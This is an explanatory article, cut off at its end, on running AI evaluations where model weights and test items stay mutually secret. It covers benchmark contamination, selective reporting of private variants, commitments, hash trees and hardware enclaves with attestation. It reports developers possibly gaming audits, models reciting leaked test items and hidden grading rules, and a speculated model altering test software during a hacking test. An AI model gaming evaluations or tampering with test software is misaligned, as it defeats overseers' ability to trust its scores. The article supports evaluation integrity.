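# Confidential and Cryptographically Verifiable Evaluation of AI Models on Secret Test Sets

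## Why both sides of an AI test want secrecy

Confidential evaluation lets the owner of an AI model and the owner of a test keep the model and the test secret from each other, while outsiders can still check the score. It combines cryptography with security features built into processors. It is needed for proprietary models, whose owners sell access to them but do not publish them. Government institutes and independent auditors test these models for ability and dangerous behaviour, but the regulators and customers who read the scores usually cannot repeat the tests.

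A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a program, the inference code, that uses the weights to turn a question into an answer. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a great quantity of text. The organisation that owns the weights and the code is the developer. The organisation that tests the model is the evaluator, and it owns a test set: a list of questions, or items, with reference answers or rules for grading. The score is the average grade. If the model M gives the answer M(x_i) to question x_i, and the grading rule g turns question and answer into a number between 0 and 1, then over n items

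$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose a standard job puts 1,000 questions to a model with 8 billion weights. If the model answers 731 correctly, S is 0.731, or 73.1 per cent. The random choice of questions gives this score a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a five-point rise from some other cause is large. The two secrets, the weights and the questions, differ greatly in size. At two bytes each, the weights fill about 16 gigabytes. Short questions would fit in less than a megabyte, which an ordinary server log can hold without anyone noticing.

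### The two ordinary arrangements

Outside testers of proprietary models commonly send their questions over the internet to the developer's servers and grade the answers. The weights stay on those servers, but the questions reach the developer as readable text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the developer could in principle observe everything the evaluator does. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether such terms cover outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them. Because of this doubt, the makers of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully held-out set away from the commercial interface.

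Test items can leak without bad intent. Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, enter a model's training before the test. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of research on closed models, noted that scientists may contaminate such a model by running a benchmark through it, even if its initial training was clean.

The interface also hides which model is answering. A version that does well in an audit may be less useful commercially, so a developer could gain by giving the auditor one version and selling another.

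Alternatively, the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, which keeps the questions private but requires a copy of the weights. This is easy when the developer publishes the weights, but it rarely happens with the leading proprietary models. Trask, Messing and colleagues, a team largely from Google and the privacy-software group OpenMined, know of no outside evaluator that has received such weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) likewise describes the historical choice as one between handing over the prompts and handing over the weights.

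Developers have good reasons to refuse to share their model weights and inference code. Bucknall and colleagues put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who has the weights and code can run the model without paying any of that. The code also reveals design improvements that competitors would want. Someone with a private copy could also misuse the model by retraining it to stop refusing requests, and the developer could not cut off access or recall a stolen copy.

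Evaluators worry about more than contamination. A test of skill in cyberattacks or weapons design may contain dangerous material. The grading method can be sensitive too, because a developer that knows exactly what the evaluator measures can raise its score without improving anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from inputs such as steering position and speed, and changed their behaviour during it.

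### What a leaked test does to a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by leaking a test on purpose. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Scores fell back to practically zero when the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, which showed that the models had learned no mathematics from the copies.

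The loss, a finer measure based on the probability a model assigns to the reference solutions, changed much sooner. After a single copy, it fell below the level that the team's fitted curve predicts for clean training with unlimited computing power. This comparison applies only to the loss, not the score, and relies on extending the curve to infinity.

Changing the score took many copies of the test in the training data. The largest model was trained on roughly 7 billion tokens (pieces of words), and one copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the training data. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, as did making the model choose its words more randomly. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their models are small by commercial standards and that the thresholds may shift with scale.

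*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and a different kind of leak. Each of its 2,048 newly written programming tasks depended on a private fact that the task did not reveal, namely which of four values belongs to a certain key. Two fine-tuned versions of each model learned opposite halves of the facts, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from a baseline equal to guessing, which is two to eight times the chance error of the standard job. After paraphrasing, the gain was still 3.21 to 10.31 points, whereas rewording had eliminated the gain in the MATH experiment. The results probably differ because the small model in the MATH experiment had memorized long solutions, while the models in *LeakScale* had learned short facts, which still help however the question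 is worded.

For models already in use, researchers have to infer contamination from behaviour. In an early attempt, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 31 models predicted the exact wording of two mathematics benchmarks better than paraphrases. About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the benchmarks' training portions, which is acceptable, though developers often don't disclose it. There were also traces of the test portions. For example, Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 25 MATH test items. Trask and colleagues cite the paper as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the models, which blurs the distinction between training and test portions.

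The evidence from 2026 is much clearer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models (models that have not yet had the further training that makes them assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models recited further test questions with their reference answers, none of which appeared in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of the programming test HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one case, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four. This correction may be too harsh, because a model may be able to solve an item that it also remembers, or too lenient, because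 the strict matching rule misses items that it remembers imperfectly.

Grading rules also leak. The same researchers had two versions of the Kimi model attempt 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which hides its tests from the model while it works. According to an automatic judge, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, the newer model gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the instructions mention none of them.

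The inference is weaker for closed models. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 directly answers up to 28 per cent of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require web search, compared with an average of 1.5 per cent for a group of much smaller open models. It treats this as leakage, although a larger model also has more general knowledge. Some tests appear not to have leaked. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) searched seven models, four of them proprietary, for memorised items from PrimeVul, a collection of security flaws in code, and found no match in 100 attempts for any model.

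### What secrecy leaves unsolved

A hidden test can still give a misleading score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which a model can earn a score without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and argue that a private test set closes only the direct route, in which the test items themselves enter training. A secret test in clinical genomics, for instance, may draw on published case reports that were in the model's training data. A question may ask the model to predict an event that happened before training ended. The questions may follow a familiar template, or the model may look up the answers during the test.

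Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the template problem in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained models on rewritten equivalents of half the items in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. The equivalents made up about four in 10,000 training examples, which is the team's estimate of how often they occur naturally. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on the other half of the items, whose equivalents the models had never seen. In the team's wider experiments, such gains mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks. All the standard filtering methods together removed less than 11 per cent of the equivalents the team found in a real training corpus. Training data that contains equivalents of a public test's items can therefore also raise scores on a secret test that closely resembles it.

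Secrecy also does not stop a developer from testing many versions and publishing the best, as one laboratory did with 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. A secret test may also have wrong reference answers, or questions that don't measure what the test is meant to measure. A cryptographic method would certify the resulting score as readily as one from a good test, and such faults are harder to find when few people may read the questions. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this objection has force and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators. They also record a complaint from Anthropic, which wrote after an audit by the group now called METR that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach.

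### Four properties of a confidential score

A score that both sides can accept and outsiders can believe needs four properties:

- Test secrecy: the developer learns neither the questions nor the grading method.
- Weight secrecy: the evaluator learns neither the weights nor the inference code.
- Correct computation: the published S really is the average grade over the agreed items.
- Model identity: the weights that produced the answers are the ones the developer says it submitted and, if the score is to mean anything to customers, the ones it sells.

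Trask and colleagues use two broader terms for what a user wants from somebody else's computer. "Privacy" covers both kinds of secrecy, and "veracity" covers computation and identity. The finer division is useful because a method can provide only one of the two properties under either term, as the two ordinary arrangements do.

| Arrangement | Test secrecy | Weight secrecy | Correct computation | Model identity |
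|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | No: the developer can read every question | Yes, apart from what the outputs give away | The evaluator grades; outsiders take its word | The evaluator takes the developer's word |
| Evaluator's machines | Yes | No: the evaluator holds a copy | The evaluator runs and grades everything; outsiders take its word | The evaluator knows which file it ran, but not which one customers use |

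The same four questions apply to any more elaborate method. For each property, one has to ask who it holds against and what people must trust for it to hold.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and for a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A developer can identify a 16-gigabyte file of weights by a 64-character hash, and changing a single weight would give a different hash.

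A hash hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. Suppose an evaluator wants to fix C as the answer to question 17 without revealing it yet. If it publishes the hash of the letter C, the developer can hash A, B, C and D to see which matches. So the evaluator joins a long random number r to the letter and publishes the hash of the two together, c = H(r ‖ C), which is called a commitment. When the evaluator later reveals r and C, anyone can recompute c and compare. Until then, the developer cannot work out the answer from c. The evaluator cannot switch the answer to B, because it would need to find another random number that gives the same c when hashed with B.

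A digital signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key for checking them. An evaluator might sign the sentence "the model with hash 9b41e0c7… scored 0.731 on the test with commitment c". If someone changes 0.731 to 0.781, the check fails. The signature does not prove that the score is correct, because an evaluator that miscounted or lied could still produce a valid one.

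### Three families of method

These tools establish which model and which test the parties mean, but the parties need an additional method to compute a score without showing each other their files.

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The chip signs a hash of the software inside, so both parties can check the software before sending in the model weights and test questions. Trask and colleagues used an enclave in the double-blind pilots of 2026. Its guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer and the software running inside it.

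Computing on encrypted or split data keeps the inputs unreadable throughout. Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on data it cannot decrypt. In multi-party computation, the parties work on random-looking shares of the inputs and reconstruct only the result. These methods need no special chip, but they multiply the computation needed to run the model and rely on assumptions about how far the participants will follow the protocol.

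Zero-knowledge proofs let the developer run the model on its own machines and prove that the committed weights produced the stated answers, without disclosing the weights. These proofs do not by themselves hide the test from the developer. In both of the audit schemes of this kind that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer sees the whole audit.

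## Agreeing what stays secret and fixing the model and test in advance

Before a confidential test, the developer and the evaluator have to agree what each will hide and what each needs to learn. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. The developer D has a private set P_D, everything it wants to keep from the evaluator, and a required set R_D, everything it needs from the evaluator. The evaluator E has corresponding sets P_E and R_E. The two have a mutual privacy problem when

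$$P_D \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$$

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. If only one side has a secret that the other needs, an ordinary arrangement can protect it. For example, an evaluator with a public test can send its questions to the developer's servers without revealing anything confidential.

### What each side hides, and from whom

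The developer wants to keep the model's weights and inference code secret, and usually its architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a competitor would gain a lot from seeing a new design. Developers also hide their training methods and their training data, which may contain personal information or invite copyright claims. They don't disclose how their safety filters work because the details would help people get round them.

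The evaluator needs some of these things. It has to know which version of the model it is testing. To measure what the model could do if misused, the evaluator may want a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It may also ask for the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which give a precise score without repeated sampling. An outsider can use the same probabilities to work out some of the model's internal dimensions, but Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could cover that risk.

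The evaluator hides its questions, its reference answers and often its grading method. For example, if a developer learns that its filter for dangerous requests will be scored only on the share of those requests it catches, the developer can raise the score by blocking nearly everything. The subject of the test can also be sensitive, since a hundred questions about one pathogen would show what a government is worried about.

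According to Bucknall and colleagues, a developer needs assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and protects whatever it receives. The developer rarely needs to read the questions, but the simplest way to get this assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, which exposes the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues' definition has two parties, but many tests also involve a cloud company that owns the computers, and most scores eventually reach the public. An inventory therefore needs a column for each of them. A typical one might look like this:

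| Secret | Owner | Hidden from the other party? | Hidden from the cloud host? | Hidden from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and inference code | Developer | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Model version | Developer | No, the evaluator needs it | No | No, but an identifier is enough |
| Questions and reference answers | Evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the test is in use |
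| Grading method | Evaluator | Often | Yes | Often |
| Subject of the test | Evaluator | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The model's answers | Both | By agreement | Yes | Yes |

The test's owner and the model's owner both have reason to keep the model's answers secret, because an answer often reveals the question, and a rival with enough answers can train an imitation of the model.

The entries have to be specific. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial between the developer Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The setup hid the institute's questions from Anthropic, but Anthropic could read the code that fed them to the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Neither exposure did harm, because the model and the questions were public stand-ins.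 In a real test, an agreement that listed only "the model" and "the test" would not have settled whether the architecture and the code should stay secret.

### Arrangements that need no special technology

Many tests don't need cryptography or special hardware. The cheapest arrangement is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the evaluator's questions. This is adequate for questions that the evaluator will use only once, or that would do little damage if they leaked. It is weak protection for a test that has to last for years, because the evaluator is unlikely to detect a breach. Evaluators also have little power to demand strict terms. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these tests are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the conditions can refuse to take part.

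The evaluator can also work on the developer's premises, on a machine with no outside connection. The weights never leave the building, and the evaluator can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. This arrangement suits investigations that depend more on deep access than on secret questions. If the questions are secret, the evaluator has to trust a machine that the developer set up, or inspect it beforehand and destroy its storage afterwards. Beers and Toner list secure facilities, long legal negotiations and limits on what researchers may ask among the reasons outside scrutiny is hard to scale up.

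A third possibility is a neutral host that both sides trust with their secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began offering this in July 2026. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models in a sequestered environment, so developers never receive the test data. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. NIST publishes the results with the names of the organisations that submitted the models.

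AITE protects the test data well against developers, but NIST holds both the data and the models. The programme's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page says NIST will protect them as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but not secret material. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) lists security good enough for operational data of this kind as an aim for the finished programme. At its launch AITE had results from a single model, and the only example the overview names is open-source, so there is no evidence yet that the owners of leading proprietary models will submit them. Bucknall and colleagues expected this difficulty with any neutral intermediary, because the developer has to give up some control over the test.

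A neutral host is enough when the developer and the evaluator both accept it and the public believes its reports. It may well be the best choice when a national laboratory tests models from domestic companies. It works less well when the developer and the evaluator come from rival countries, or when the weights are so valuable that the developer will not let any outsider hold them.

### RUSI's recommendations on secure access

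Whichever arrangement the parties choose, they also need everyday security rules. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes a set for outside evaluators, meaning evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. The authors wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

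Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first, the evaluator can only send questions and read answers. At the second, it sees some of the internals, such as token probabilities, or can train the model further on its own data. At the third, it has the weights, the architecture and the training data. They rate how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They consider permission to change the model's internals the most dangerous and plain questioning among the safest, though they still rate questioning's contribution to model theft as medium because the model could be imitated.

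Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of these risks, though they list none for tampering with the model. To prevent theft, the developer should provide enclaves or working environments from which nobody can export files, and the contract should require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards. Login credentials should expire automatically. Contracts should also set a deadline, in hours, for evaluators to report a dangerous capability, and should protect good-faith research from legal liability. For the longer term, they want common names for levels of access, shared standards for granting and revoking it, and a way to pool reports of security incidents.

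These measures are sensible for protecting a model, but the framework gives little protection to a test. None of its risk categories covers the developer seeing the evaluator's questions. Two of its controls, reviewing session logs and query patterns, would show the developer exactly what the evaluator is asking. An evaluator with a secret test would have to negotiate an exception. For instance, the developer's log might record the time, the account and the number of tokens but no text, while the evaluator keeps a full encrypted log for an arbitrator to open in a dispute.

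### Fixing the model and the test before the run

Secrecy gives both sides opportunities to cheat. A developer could replace the model halfway through the test, and an evaluator could drop questions after seeing the answers. Commitments prevent both, because each party publishes, before the test, a value that fixes its secret files. The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer fixes the model. It draws a long random number r_M, known as a salt, and computes the commitment c_M = H(r_M ‖ weights). It makes a second commitment to the inference code.
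2. The evaluator fixes the items. It draws a separate salt r_i for each question x_i with reference answer a_i, computes L_i = H(i ‖ r_i ‖ x_i ‖ a_i), and combines these hashes into a single value, the root of a hash tree.
3. The evaluator fixes the grading code and the settings. The settings include the instructions that precede each question, the maximum length of an answer, the randomness of the model's word choice, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals.
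4. Both parties sign their commitments, and an independent service adds a signed date and time. Only then does either side send anything secret into the test.
5. The parties enter the run in a register before it starts. Afterwards they add the score, or a note that the run failed and why.

The same weights saved in a different order give a different hash. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, deals with this by fixing one standard way of writing the file and splitting large models into numbered chunks. The inference code needs its own commitment because different code can produce different answers from the same weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes hashing both the weights and the inference code when a model is tested and again when it is in use.

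Salting the hash of the weights hides whether two models are the same. Nobody can guess 16 gigabytes of weights, but without a salt the same file always gives the same hash, so a competitor could tell that a "new" model is identical to last year's, or that it is a published model under another name. The developer may not expect to reveal this, but customers might like to know it, so the parties should agree in the inventory whether it stays secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing else about it. A salted commitment can serve as this identifier, and the developer cannot later attach it to a different file.

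The developer can open its commitment only to a regulator by handing over the salt and the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this use and another in which the developer keeps the weights secret and refers to the commitment in a zero-knowledge proof.

### The hash tree and its salts

A hash tree lets the evaluator prove something about a single question without showing all the others, which would be impossible if it hashed the whole test as one file. The evaluator hashes L_1 together with L_2, L_3 with L_4 and so on, which gives half as many hashes. It then pairs and hashes these in the same way until only one hash, the root, is left. If anyone alters a word in any question, the root changes.

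If someone later disputes question 17, the evaluator shows an auditor the question, its reference answer, its salt and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, for training data, that a proof for one of n documents needs about log₂ n neighbouring hashes. For 1,000 questions this is ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256, and the auditor sees none of the other 999 questions.

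The salts are necessary because answers to multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. The proof for question 17 contains L_18, the hash of its neighbour. Suppose question 18 comes from an old examination, so that the auditor can find its text but not the official answer. Without a salt, the auditor could find the answer that matches L_18 in at most four guesses. With a random 128-bit salt, the auditor would have to try up to 4 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or more than 10³⁹. Each question needs its own salt, because opening question 17 would reveal a shared one and the four guesses would work again.

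Settings also need a salt if the evaluator wants to hide them, because the number of attempts and the length of an answer each have only a few plausible values.

### The order of the steps

Commitments don't prevent manipulation if the parties make them too late. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification workflow in which the developer sees the audit data before committing to its model. The developer could then adjust the model to that data before committing to it. The commitment would be valid, but the score would be misleading. The evaluator also has to commit to the questions and grading rule before it sees any answers. Otherwise, it could remove questions the model did well on or choose the grading rule that gives the result it prefers.

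The timestamp lets outsiders check the order later, but it proves only that a file existed by a certain date, not that nobody else had seen the questions before then.

### Why every run belongs in the register

A developer could follow the first four steps with many models and report only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. A statistical model turns the votes into model ratings. Using data from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unnamed variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. The site published scores only for models that became public.

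The best of several scores is too high on average, even if all the models are equally good, because the luckiest one wins. If S_1 to S_N are the scores of N equally good variants and each contains some chance error, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[S_k]$$

For the 1,000-question test with a true score of 73.1 per cent, the standard error is 1.4 points. The best of 27 independent results would on average be about two standard errors too high, at 75.9 per cent, with no improvement in the model. The overestimate would be smaller if all 27 variants answered the same questions, because similar models tend to get the same ones right.

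Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team acknowledges that most of its members worked for or with Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

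In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company behind the site, disputes the size of the effect. It correctly notes that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, but a developer that can pick the higher of two uncertain scores benefits from that uncertainty. LMArena's objection to the simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and LMArena says that the assumed spread between variants, which determines the result, was arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the bias fades as users cast new votes after the release.

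So the size of the effect on Chatbot Arena is uncertain. But a fixed secret test is more exposed to this effect, because no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. The closest substitute for those votes would be to retest the winning model on questions held in reserve.

The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unnamed variants and receive the results privately. A score from before the release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a model listed shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. A commitment to the weights would make it possible to check that statement.

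Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many a developer can test at once. The software developer Simon Willison argued that publishing the hidden scores would also show how well companies are doing at building useful models. In a confidential test, the evaluator can enforce a complete register of runs, because no run can take place without the evaluator's questions. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can quietly delete a bad result. Without the register, the evaluator could commit to ten tests and publish only the model's worst result.

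### What a commitment cannot show

A commitment fixes a file but doesn't prove anything about its contents. The developer could commit to a model that it copied from a competitor, trained on leaked questions or built specially for the test. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which presents a method for checking a model's answers against committed weights, assumes that the commitment is to the right weights. To trace where a model came from, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating parts of the training run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with that of the model in use. This requires far more access than an ordinary test.

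A commitment also cannot show that the questions are good, but the hash tree allows a spot check. After the evaluator has published the root, an independent expert picks 50 of the 1,000 questions at random and examines them in confidence. If 50 questions in the whole test are faulty, the expert has about a 93 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The expert must choose the sample because an evaluator would show its best questions.

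A commitment also does not prove that anyone used the committed files. A developer could publish c_M and then answer the questions with another model, or an evaluator could make up the score. Outsiders need separate evidence that the committed model answered the committed questions, such as a zero-knowledge proof or remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running. Even with this evidence, the developer could swap the model after the test.

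### The standard job

The computation needed to produce this evidence depends heavily on the size of the test, so a fair comparison of methods needs a fixed example. The standard job is to run a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 questions of 300 tokens each, or roughly 220 English words. The weights, inference code, questions and grading method all stay secret, and only the average score is revealed. In one version the model writes 200-token answers, and in the other it answers multiple-choice questions with a single token.

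| | 200-token answers | One-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Tokens written | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The operation counts use the rule of thumb that a model performs one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. By this measure, the long version takes less than twice as much work. It is much slower in practice because a model processes all the tokens of a question together but generates its answer one token at a time, with each new token requiring another pass through all 8 billion weights. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes in a row, so a method that adds a second to every pass delays it by 200 seconds, compared with one second for a one-token answer.

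## Running the test inside a hardware enclave

An enclave prevents the machine's owner from reading the data inside it, but runs the model on unencrypted numbers, so it avoids the heavy arithmetic of encrypted computation. Chipmakers designed enclaves to protect a customer's data from the cloud company whose computer the customer rents. A confidential test involves two customers on the same machine, one with a secret model and the other with a secret test set, and the chip alone doesn't protect either customer's secret from the other.

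### Keys, encrypted memory and measurement

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two common kinds of enclave. Each protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The cloud company runs the server and the hypervisor, the program that creates the virtual machines. Without an enclave, the hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory.

Trask and colleagues explain that the protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

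The chip generates a new key each time an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. A hypervisor that copies the enclave's memory gets only encrypted data, and so does a technician who removes the memory modules. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

Encryption doesn't show which program is running. A perfectly sealed enclave could contain a program that sends every question to the developer. The system therefore measures its software, which means that it hashes each layer while loading it. The layers include the firmware that starts the machine, the kernel at the core of the operating system, the program that manages software packages called containers, and the application itself. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. If L_k is the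 k-th layer, the running measurement is

$$m_k = H\big(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(L_k)\big)$$

where m_0 is a fixed starting value. The last value depends on every layer and on their order. A tampered kernel cannot hide, because the firmware has recorded its hash before the kernel executes a single instruction. The kernel could falsify the entries for later layers but could not remove its own.

### The signed report and the release of keys

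When one of the parties asks what the enclave is running, the chip signs an attestation report:

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\ \text{nonce},\ pk_E\big)$$

Here m is the final measurement. The nonce is a random number the party has just chosen, and it stops the host from replaying a report that the chip signed before somebody changed the software. The last item, pk_E, is a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and the matching private key never leaves the enclave. The party encrypts what it sends with pk_E. Otherwise a dishonest host could show a genuine report from one machine and direct the data to another.

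*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on an attestation report. The signature must trace back to the chip manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match a reference value that the verifying party trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. Bicakci also notes that a valid report certifies the process, not the quality of the decision.

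The report also describes the software only as it was at launch, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program can change what the program does without changing m. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered the test software during a hacking test, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. That would require measuring the software again during the run.

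The developer and the evaluator can make decryption conditional on the report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the procedure for weights. The developer encrypts the weights and can store them almost anywhere, while a key management service holds the decryption key. The enclave sends the service its attestation report. If the report passes the checks, the service encrypts the decryption key with pk_E and returns it, and the enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory. If someone has added even a logging tool to the enclave, the measurement differs and the service does not release the key. The evaluator can protect its questions in the same way.

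### Adding a GPU

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs) to run at a useful speed, and a GPU is a separate device with its own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can be included in the enclave's protection. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls prevent the host's operating system and administrators from accessing it. The enclave on the main processor encrypts weights and questions before sending them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them inside the protected region after its security components have verified the environment.

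Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the GPU must disable its debugging functions and performance counters, which could otherwise reveal what it is computing. They also consider a design in which the GPU holds the decryption keys, so the main processor only forwards encrypted data and needs no enclave. A GPU without a confidential mode can still be attached to the main processor's enclave, but data then travels between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is not fully secure. The double-blind pilots of 2026 combined an Intel TDX enclave with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, for which Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 per cent.

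### Why builds have to be reproducible

A party can learn from a measurement such as 7d31a0… that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not what the software does. To find out, the party has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that measurement. Ordinary build tools make this hard because they insert dates, file paths and other incidental details, so two people who compile the same source code can get different hashes.

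A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets the same bits. The evaluator can then rebuild the enclave's software or ask an auditor to do it. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, packing it into a container and turning the container into an enclave image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that if one party controls the build, the others cannot rule out that it added something. If the build can't be made fully reproducible, the parties can use tools to compare the finished program with its source, or adopt an image that an independent organisation has built and vouches for. Somebody also has to read all the source code, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting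 from an empty container and adding only what the enclave needs.

Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the processor's internal code or the firmware of its security unit, because both are closed-source. The parties therefore have to trust Intel or AMD for these lowest layers. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable, since the same company already vouches for the signatures. They add that a party can reject outdated firmware versions, and that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud host cannot install a special version to target one customer.

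Their own pilot fell short of this standard in the layers above. It used Confidential Space, Google's open-source operating system for enclaves, which has published reference hashes. Outsiders have validated its build process, but they cannot reproduce individual builds because each one takes private signing keys as input. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, even though Google owned both the cloud and the model under test.

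### Protecting two users from each other

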